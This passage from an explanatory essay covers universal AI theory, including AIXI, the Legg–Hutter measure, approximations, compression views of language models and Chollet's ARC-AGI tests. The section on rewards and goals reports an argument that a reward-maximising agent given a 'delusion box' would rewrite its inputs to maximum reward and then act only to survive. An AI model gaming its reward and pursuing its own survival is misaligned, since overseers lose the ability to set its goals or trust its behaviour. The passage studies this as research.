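π is the agent, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and represents how well it achieves its goals there. The sum provides the wide range, and the weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> makes simple environments count for more. Each value of *V* lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

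The usual way to keep an endless sum of rewards finite is to count each reward a little less than the one before. If each counts 5% less, an agent gains almost nothing by planning more than about 20 cycles ahead, but some tasks need a longer plan. Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward, which each environment can spread over time differently, so they don't have to choose a rate.

Their weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely intricate environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment would be easy, but it would have a small weight because a model of it takes a long program.

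Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it contains Kolmogorov complexity. But Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents sensibly.

| Agent | How it acts | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action at random | Exploits no pattern, however simple |
| Deep Blue | Plays chess | Excels in one complex environment and fails elsewhere |
| Basic | Keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation; takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise | Exploits simple patterns in very many environments |
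| Two-back | Does the same with a table covering the last two cycles | Can also learn to alternate between two actions |
| Two-forward | Also considers the next two rewards together | Can also give up a small reward now for a larger one next |
| AIXI | Plans over all computable environments | Reaches the maximum |

They rank the random agent lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly, and place Deep Blue below the basic agent. Deep Blue's low score fits the idea of *general* intelligence, because if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

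An environment that simulates a playground slide shows the difference between the two-back and two-forward agents. Resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward that sliding down would give in the same cycle, and climbing gives none. An agent that considers only the next reward mostly rests. An agent that always climbs and then slides gets more than five times as much reward as one that always rests.

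These rankings rest on plausible arguments, not calculations. In the example for the two-back agent, the environment gives a reward whenever the agent switches between "up" and "down", and the reward halves every cycle. After ten cycles, more than 99.9% of the reward is gone, and the agent has hardly begun to fill its table. A larger table also takes longer to fill, so the two-back agent could score below the basic agent wherever early rewards matter most. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. The human brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning programs might not be far behind it on this measure.

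### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI gets the highest score because Υ averages over environments with the same weights that AIXI uses for planning. The weights match because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equation. AIXI's top score is therefore evidence of its intelligence only if one already accepts that intelligence means average reward under these weights.

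Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but that another agent may do better in any particular environment.

One of Hutter's examples shows why no agent could be best in every environment. An agent must choose between two doors on its first move. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other to hell, where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. The agent can't know which environment it is in before choosing, so whichever door it picks, that door leads to hell in one of them. In the environment where AIXI picks the wrong door, an agent that happened to prefer the other one would beat it without being more intelligent.

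Legg and Hutter make the same point with an example about money. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a person about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The person wins a note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person has learned to say yes. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given the evidence.

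Acting can also take far longer to learn than predicting. Suppose a safe has a 20-bit combination and gives no hints. A predictor that guesses the combination one bit at a time, and sees each bit after guessing it, makes at most 20 mistakes. An agent trying to open the safe rules out only one combination with each failed attempt. Whatever order it tries them in, it may need all 1,048,576 attempts. Solomonoff's limit therefore has no useful equivalent for agents, including AIXI.

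A weaker requirement is that AIXI should eventually act as well as possible from its current situation, even if it made mistakes on the way there. Hutter conjectured that it would, at least on average over time, but Laurent Orseau proved that it does not always do so. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) explains that the main idea of the proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The lever that AIXI never pulls is a small example. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that AIXI's estimate of the rewards from its own behaviour becomes accurate over time, though it can still be wrong about behaviour it has stopped trying.

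In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) cite a proof that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, can come arbitrarily close to the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. Their agent acts at random in a small fraction of cycles. They prove that it comes as close to the best possible behaviour as its designer wants if its hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour brings.

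This kind of persistence can be fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything unless it has found nearly perfect rewards that last forever. They proved that it is certain either to be destroyed eventually or to lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which would severely handicap a capable agent. AIXI's tendency to give up on unpromising experiments may therefore be sensible in a world with irreversible accidents.

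Hutter also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls this property trivial because every agent has it. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does. That leaves the claim about averages, which depends on which universal machine one uses to measure program length.

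### Where knowledge and processing power appear

Knowledge enters AIXI's equation through the prior and the history. The prior contains only the assumptions that the environment is computable and that simpler environments are more likely. The history is a perfect record of every action, observation and reward. Together they determine which programs remain possible models of the environment and how much weight each has.

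An expert's opinions also fit this scheme. Hutter (2007) suggests in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that one can obtain a person's prior by updating the universal prior on everything the person has experienced. A doctor would then differ from an AIXI agent with no experience only in her history and her limited ability to use it.

AIXI starts with almost no information about our world. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, which would have to learn to see, speak and move its limbs from scratch. Without a teacher at first, it would run out of battery. For this reason Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model. A fair test would give AIXI the model's training data first. A specialised method might still do better on a few chosen tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tests widened.

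If the agent's history includes a manual that gives the safe's combination, very little uncertainty about the environment remains, and the agent may need only a few attempts instead of a million. Each relevant bit of information halves the number of combinations left to try. Dendral's chemical rules similarly replaced an enormous search through possible molecules.

Processing power does not appear in the equation, because Hutter assumes that AIXI has as much as it needs. With two possible actions and four possible replies per cycle, AIXI would have to compare about 10<sup>18</sup> futures to plan 20 cycles ahead and about 10<sup>90</sup> to plan 100 cycles ahead. For each future, it also has to add up the weights of infinitely many programs.

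Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory could not do this exactly. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely, given the bits so far. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing the less likely bit each time, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor learns all computable sequences, which no computable predictor can do, so researchers can only build approximations of it.

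Unlimited computation would not make the problem of intelligence trivial. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, notes that it would let a program play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but the same method would not work for driving a car, because nobody has written down exactly how roads and other drivers behave. AIXI specifies precisely how an agent without such a description should act on its experience.

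Hutter's two programs that give the same answers at different speeds would get the same Legg–Hutter score, because the environment waits for the agent's next action. A speed explosion would therefore raise an agent's score only if the agent used the extra computation to choose better actions. The theory doesn't estimate how much better those actions would be.

More computation cannot eliminate every delay. AIXI has unlimited computation and makes the best possible use of its evidence, but it might still need a million attempts to open the safe. Machines that design better machines would face the same problem whenever they lacked the information to predict how a design would perform and had to build and test it.

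## Objections to the universal theory and attempts to make it computable

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. Any computable world has a very short program on a machine designed to favour it. The choice of machine does little harm to prediction. If a new machine can simulate the old one after reading a seven-bit prefix, switching to it adds about seven to the limit on how many wrong guesses Solomonoff's predictor can make. There is no similar guarantee for an agent that chooses actions.

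### The choice of machine

Jan Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always do nothing", and add a world where every reward is 0 forever once the agent breaks the rule. Until then, this world behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all computable worlds. A prior that gives this world most of the weight is called a *dogmatic prior*.

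If the punishing world has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture and the highest possible reward is 1, an agent that breaks the rule can expect at most 1/101. Following the rule brings the same reward in both cases, so AIXI follows it whenever it expects more than about 0.01 from doing so. Experience does not correct this, because an agent that follows the rule sees the same things in both cases. The weights therefore never change, and AIXI never breaks the rule to tell the cases apart. If the task is to guess bits and the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

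The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. With a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another.

Every agent is also *Pareto optimal*, as AIXI is, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival behaves differently from an agent, there is a first situation in which their choices differ. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's choice and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse in that environment.

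Nobody has found a workable definition of a "natural" machine, so the objection cannot yet be answered by counting only natural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Another approach is to require short translations to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine, and the requirement excludes only some of the bad priors. It excludes Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior*, which scrambles the agent's actions so that all of them look equally good for its whole life. For a life of a million cycles, that prior's machine needs a million extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The requirement does not exclude the dogmatic prior in the example if the rule is simple, because its machine needs only about seven extra bits and the translation in the other direction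 is also short.

The prior can also be learned from data. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) spreads weight over all universal machines and updates it on a collection of sequences, much as training adjusts a language model. The method's total loss exceeds that of the process that generated the data by at most −log<sub>2</sub> of that process's starting weight. This limit does not grow with the amount of data, so the average extra loss per sequence shrinks towards zero. But Young also proves that the method is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some machine. It is just as incomputable, and it replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of starting weights.

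Data would correct a dogmatic AIXI only if they included a departure from the rule. If a teacher chose AIXI's first thousand actions and one of them broke the rule without disaster, AIXI would immediately rule out the punishing world. However, a different machine could give a high prior weight to a world in which the punishment starts after the teacher stops. Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. This removes the dependence on the machine in the long run, but it exposes the agent to the fatal accidents that Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied.

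### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's equation models the world as a program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI is outside that program, but a real agent runs on hardware in the world, which other things can damage, copy or predict. AIXI could learn that low rewards tend to follow a certain action. But none of its hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI's own calculation, because they are all computable and that calculation is not. Researchers call this the embedding problem.

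Two AIXI agents playing a game have the same difficulty. Each is part of the other's environment, so each agent's prior gives no weight to its true environment, and the theorems about learning the truth do not apply. Limiting computation does not solve this by itself. An agent that considers every program that finishes within a million steps needs far more than a million steps, so it is not among its own hypotheses.

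In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a consistent way around this. Their agents can query an imaginary device called an oracle about whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. That program may query the oracle too. It could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, which would make either fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability equals the threshold and the random answer is allowed.

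With such an oracle, an agent can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that such agents, if they explore suitably, come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. No computer can implement the oracle, but a program can approach its answers over time.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to put the agent inside the world it models. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its choices therefore give it evidence about what similar agents will do.

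This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if an agent expects its partner to make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, as it certainly is for two identical programs. The universal prior favors such expectations because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

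Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice does not cause its partner's. Meulemans and colleagues have shown that an ideal agent can consistently be part of its world, but that agent is no more computable than AIXI.

### Worlds unlike ours

The Legg–Hutter measure averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, nearly all of which are nothing like ours. If the shortest program for a world like ours takes 1,000 bits, that world's weight is about 10<sup>−301</sup>, so an agent that failed completely in it would lose no more than that from its score.

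Defenders can answer that our world is full of simple problems, such as learning that a lever works only after a bell has rung. An agent that learns every simple pattern in other worlds will learn many of the patterns in ours. A general learning method is unlikely to produce an agent that succeeds everywhere except in our world by accident, though someone could build one deliberately. Solomonoff's predictor is less open to the objection, because the limit on its errors holds in each computable world separately.

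Researchers can also weight the average towards the worlds that matter. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) prove that almost any computable distribution over programs, not just fair coin flips, leads to a universal prior if it gives every program some chance. In their experiments, a better distribution made interesting programs 137 times as common. But the theorem also holds for useless distributions, so anyone who picks a good one is adding knowledge about the world.

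### Rewards and goals

AIXI maximises a number that arrives through an input channel, whatever its designer meant the number to represent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving ideal agents a "delusion box" that could rewrite their inputs. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would set its reward to the maximum and then act only to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

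Replacing the reward with a goal defined by what the agent observes does not solve the problem, because the agent can fake those observations too. The goal would have to refer to the world itself, which the agent knows only through its inputs.

The objection matters less if one only wants to measure ability. An examiner who controls the rewards can test an agent on any goal that rewards can express. A high score would show that the agent is good at getting rewards, but not what it would do once it controlled them itself.

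### Charging for running time

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that accounts for both program length and running time. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each ℓ-bit program a 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> share of the time. If an ℓ-bit program finds and checks an answer in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × *t* steps, apart from a small constant factor.

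The factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> stays the same however large the problem is, so Levin search's running time grows no faster than the best program's. But if a program solves the problem in one second, the search takes about 12 days when the program has 20 bits, 34 years when it has 30, and 36 million years when it has 50. Knowing one bit of the program in advance saves as much time as doubling the computer's speed, so knowing 30 bits saves as much as a billionfold increase in processing power.

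The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same trade-off between program length and running time to prediction in his *speed prior* (2002). Roughly, a program's weight halves with every extra bit and with every doubling of its running time. A 20-bit program that takes a billion steps counts about as much as a 40-bit program that takes a thousand. In 2016 Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that a variant of this prior learns to predict any source whose probabilities can be estimated reasonably fast. Computing the variant's predictions can still take doubly exponential time, so it is impractical for all but tiny problems.

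AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate their reward, and keeps only the programs with such a proof. In each cycle it runs all of these and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

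Each cycle of AIXI*tl* takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, the supercomputer LineShine would need 18,000 years per cycle even if every program took only one step. The choice of machine also remains a problem. The "Gödel prior" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

### A version that plays games

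In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built a much faster approximation, an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the two parts of AIXI's equation that require heavy computation.

The agent averages over *suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the last few, instead of over all programs. For example, one tree might predict a 1 with 90% probability after 00 and 20% probability after anything else. There are about 10<sup>181</sup> possible trees that look back at most ten bits, but a method called context tree weighting (CTW) can calculate their exact weighted average with about ten small updates per bit, because the trees share most of their branches. The agent also samples possible futures at random instead of examining all of them, and spends more time on the promising ones. This *Monte Carlo* search resembles the search in Go programs.

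Without being told the rules of any game, the agent had to learn from observations and rewards how to get through small mazes and play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It came close to the best possible play on most of these after tens of thousands to millions of turns. In a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

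This shows that one design based on AIXI can learn quite different games. But MC-AIXI-CTW is not universal, because it can't use information that appeared before the stretch of bits its trees cover. It also needed far more practice than a person, who can learn tic-tac-toe in minutes.

### Prediction as compression

Large language models are a very different candidate for approximate universal prediction, and the main argument for them starts from data compression. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It encodes each symbol in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave that symbol, so better predictions make shorter files. Training a language model to reduce its loss therefore also makes it a better compressor. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the ideal limit, in which Solomonoff's predictor corresponds to a compressor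 that shrinks data to their Kolmogorov complexity.

Since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, now one gigabyte, on the premise that good compression requires intelligence. Programs that use neural networks lead the contest, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026).

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. The model had evidently learned something about patterns that also applies outside text.

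However, decompressing the files also requires the model, and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, confirm that large models compress worse than standard compressors once their parameters are included in the compressed size. The researchers also trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. These models could compress several kinds of data but, unlike large models, usually did poorly on kinds they had not been trained on.

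Counting the parameters is not always fair, because if sender and receiver both run the same training program, they can encode and decode each piece of data as the model learns, without sending the parameters. A model then compresses well only if it learns quickly.

### Training on random programs

A network can learn to average over programs without anyone calculating the average. In the earlier example, one program prints only 1s, one repeats 110 and one flips a coin. If one of these three programs, chosen at random by weight, generates each training sequence, 95.5% of the sequences start with 1. A network that minimises its loss must therefore give a first bit of 1 a probability of 95.5%, as the mixture does. Its predictions for every later bit must also match the mixture's.

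Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with random programs in a language with only seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. They prove that as the limits on programs, data and sequence length go to infinity, the best possible network becomes Solomonoff's predictor. The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that training finds the right parameters.

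The experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues support a weaker conclusion, and they do not claim that their networks are universal. Larger networks predicted better. On simpler data for which context tree weighting is the best possible method, the largest transformers matched it. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. But they failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on.

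Elliot Catt and colleagues extended the idea to agents in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own later actions instead of searching through all its future choices for the best plan, as AIXI does. It uses these predictions to estimate the reward that would follow each action available now, and takes the action with the highest estimate. As it improves, it also learns to predict better choices, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves its search preferred. They proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but it still needs an incomputable universal predictor.

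### How close language models come

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that language models are not approximate universal predictors, because training fits a model to the text it receives and no step gives shorter programs more weight. They also tested 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences from a fixed class of programs, and compared them with a simple method that predicts from how often each symbol has appeared so far.

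A mixture that gives this counting method a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The result counts strongly against most of these models. It is less clear for the three that levelled off, because a mixture that gave the counting method between 1/128 and 1/8,192 of its weight would also level off. The largest models of 2026 are also much bigger than any tested.

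Zenil and colleagues are right on the theoretical point that the training objective does not supply a universal prior. In Grau-Moya's experiments, the prior came from the random programs that generated the data. Language models train mostly on text that people wrote, so even a perfectly trained one would average over the processes behind human writing. Such a model would be less universal but more useful for human tasks.

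Sterkenburg raises the more basic objection that, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Calling a language model an approximation therefore conveys very little unless one also states how good the approximation is.

### Small average errors, large rare ones

An approximation that predicts well on average can still fail badly in individual environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose total expected loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture. Its extra squared error, averaged over all environments by their weights, is at most about 0.69η, but in a single environment of complexity *K* the extra error can be of the order of η × 2<sup>*K*</sup>.

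Their proof uses an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about one in a billion. A predictor could guess blindly for the next million bits after this opening and still lose only about a thousandth of a bit on average, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always starts this way, it would be useless for those million bits. The choice of machine also matters more here than for the exact predictor. If the test environments are weighted using a machine whose program lengths differ from the training machine's by up to ten bits, Li and Teng's limit on the average damage grows about a millionfold.

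Planning can make this worse. An agent that uses an imperfect model to choose actions tends to choose those for which the model is too optimistic, and these may lead to situations that were rare in training. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves that the effects of rare situations and rare environments can multiply. If the agent enters certain situations a thousand times as often as they occurred in the training data, the possible error in a rare environment can also be a thousand times as large. This matters for designs such as Golden Handcuffs, a cautious universal agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor. Its safety proofs assume an ideal predictor, and an agent with an approximate one might hand over control at the wrong moments.

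These are worst cases, and developers can protect performance on rare tasks, but only on kinds of task they have thought of. If they draw a fraction λ of the training data from a family of such tasks, the extra error from imperfect training is at most of the order of η/λ, however rare the family was before. With 1% of the data, η is multiplied by 100 instead of possibly billions.

### Whether scaling leads to superintelligence

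Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. The theory gives a coherent meaning to predicting and acting far better than people do. But a forecast that scaling will produce superintelligence also needs a rate of improvement, which the limit theorems do not provide. They do not determine how much better a network becomes when its training computation grows tenfold, or whether the next improvement will take ten times as much computation or a billion times as much.

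They also assume that training finds the best network, which may not happen. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a training objective that favours short descriptions and has strong guarantees in the limit. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well. Standard training methods starting from random parameters failed to find that solution, and more computation would not necessarily fix this.

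The achievements of large models so far are better evidence for the forecasts. The recent ones that Genewein and colleagues list include an AI-constructed proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. No training text contained that proof, so models do not inevitably fail on rare and difficult problems. However, the proof took a very large amount of computation, and a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof.

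## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero each play a board game better than any person, but Deep Blue got its skill mostly from its programmers and AlphaGo Zero from millions of practice games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that neither kind of success demonstrates intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

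His extreme case is a table that stores the right move for every situation in its training data. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game without learning anything that carries over to another. A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top players but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably.

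### The formula and two chess players

For a single task, Chollet's formula is roughly

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value. The last three terms are fractions of the information in the *solution*, the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

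| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Priors | The share of the solution that the system contains before training |
| Experience | The relevant information that each step of training offers and the system does not yet have, added up over all steps |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution found neither in the untrained system nor in the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training |

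Suppose two players reach the same strength at chess, one after ten games and the other after ten million. The shortest program that plays this well within normal time limits is 4,000 bits long, and both players start with half of it, including the rules. The first player learns everything it can from each game, so if a game offers 200 relevant bits, ten games supply the missing 2,000. The second player learns so little from each game that an average game still offers it one new bit. Over ten million games, it is offered ten million bits, which is 2,500 times the length of the program.

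| | Ten games | Ten million games |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

The first player scores 2,500 times as high, rather than a million times, because experience is measured by the amount of relevant new information, not the number of games. A third player whose designers had built in the whole program would need no games, but it would score zero because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

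This example depends on a time limit, which Chollet's formula doesn't include. Without a time limit, the shortest program for perfect chess is little more than the rules and an exhaustive search, so the formula, taken literally, gives chess almost no generalisation difficulty for anyone who knows the rules. Nobody can calculate the formula's exact value either. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid.

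He also doubts that the simplest rule that fits the past is the best guide to the future. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, which fails if the next number, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. The universal prior would give the most weight to the shorter program.

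### What each definition counts

| | Legg–Hutter measure | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Total reward, including reward during learning | Skill at the end of training |
| Data used | Matters only if slow learning costs reward | Lowers the score |
| Knowledge built in | Free, and raises the score if it helps | Lowers the score |
| Computation | Not counted | Not counted, but Chollet suggests it as an optional extra |
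| Tasks | All computable environments | A chosen range, such as tasks people can do |

Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible minds because he thinks even human intelligence is quite specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

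In "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system must have finite processing power, respond in real time, and accept tasks and information that its designers did not foresee.

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but it is not intelligent by Wang's definition, because it has unlimited computation and its environment doesn't change until it acts. It starts out ignorant of its environment, but it never has to choose which possibilities to consider, since it can consider them all. AIXI might still do well by Chollet's formula, which ignores computation. Wang's definition has no formula, so it is hard to use to forecast how fast intelligence will grow.

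### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of the test's 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get every cell right. The tasks assume only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that Chollet believes people are born with. He kept 200 tasks secret so that developers could not prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task.

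The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks. Chollet called the result a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and that even the cheaper setting cost about $20 per task, while a person would do one for about $5.

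By then Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the contests. The foundation found that many tasks in the first version could be solved by brute-force search, and released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules take more steps to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 in the first version.

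The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. The designers used program length to keep the games distinct. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of a separate program for each.

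The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25% of the credit. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people finished each one. An average person would probably not finish them all.

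When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

| Test | System | Score | Running cost per task or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, December 2026 | 91.25% | About $0.42 at most |
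| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up, September 2026 | 62.7% | $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between moves, September 2026 | 99.9% | $342 |

The $0.42 limit comes from ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which gives contest entries a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks. For comparison, the foundation paid its human players between $13 and $21 per game. In the standard set-up, Astra's medium reasoning setting scored only 38.6% and cost almost twice as much as its maximum setting, because it needed many more moves.

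*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest ARC-AGI-3 results. In the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but Astra scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The best contest entry, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56%.

### Learned or bought

The foundation believes that much of the skill models show on its first two tests comes from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the colours ARC tasks use for those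 numbers, so it had evidently seen many such tasks before.

Chollet and his colleagues accept that reasoning models have had some real ability to adapt to new tasks since late 2024. But they think this ability depends on how much knowledge of a field the model already contains, whereas people can reason about things they know little about.

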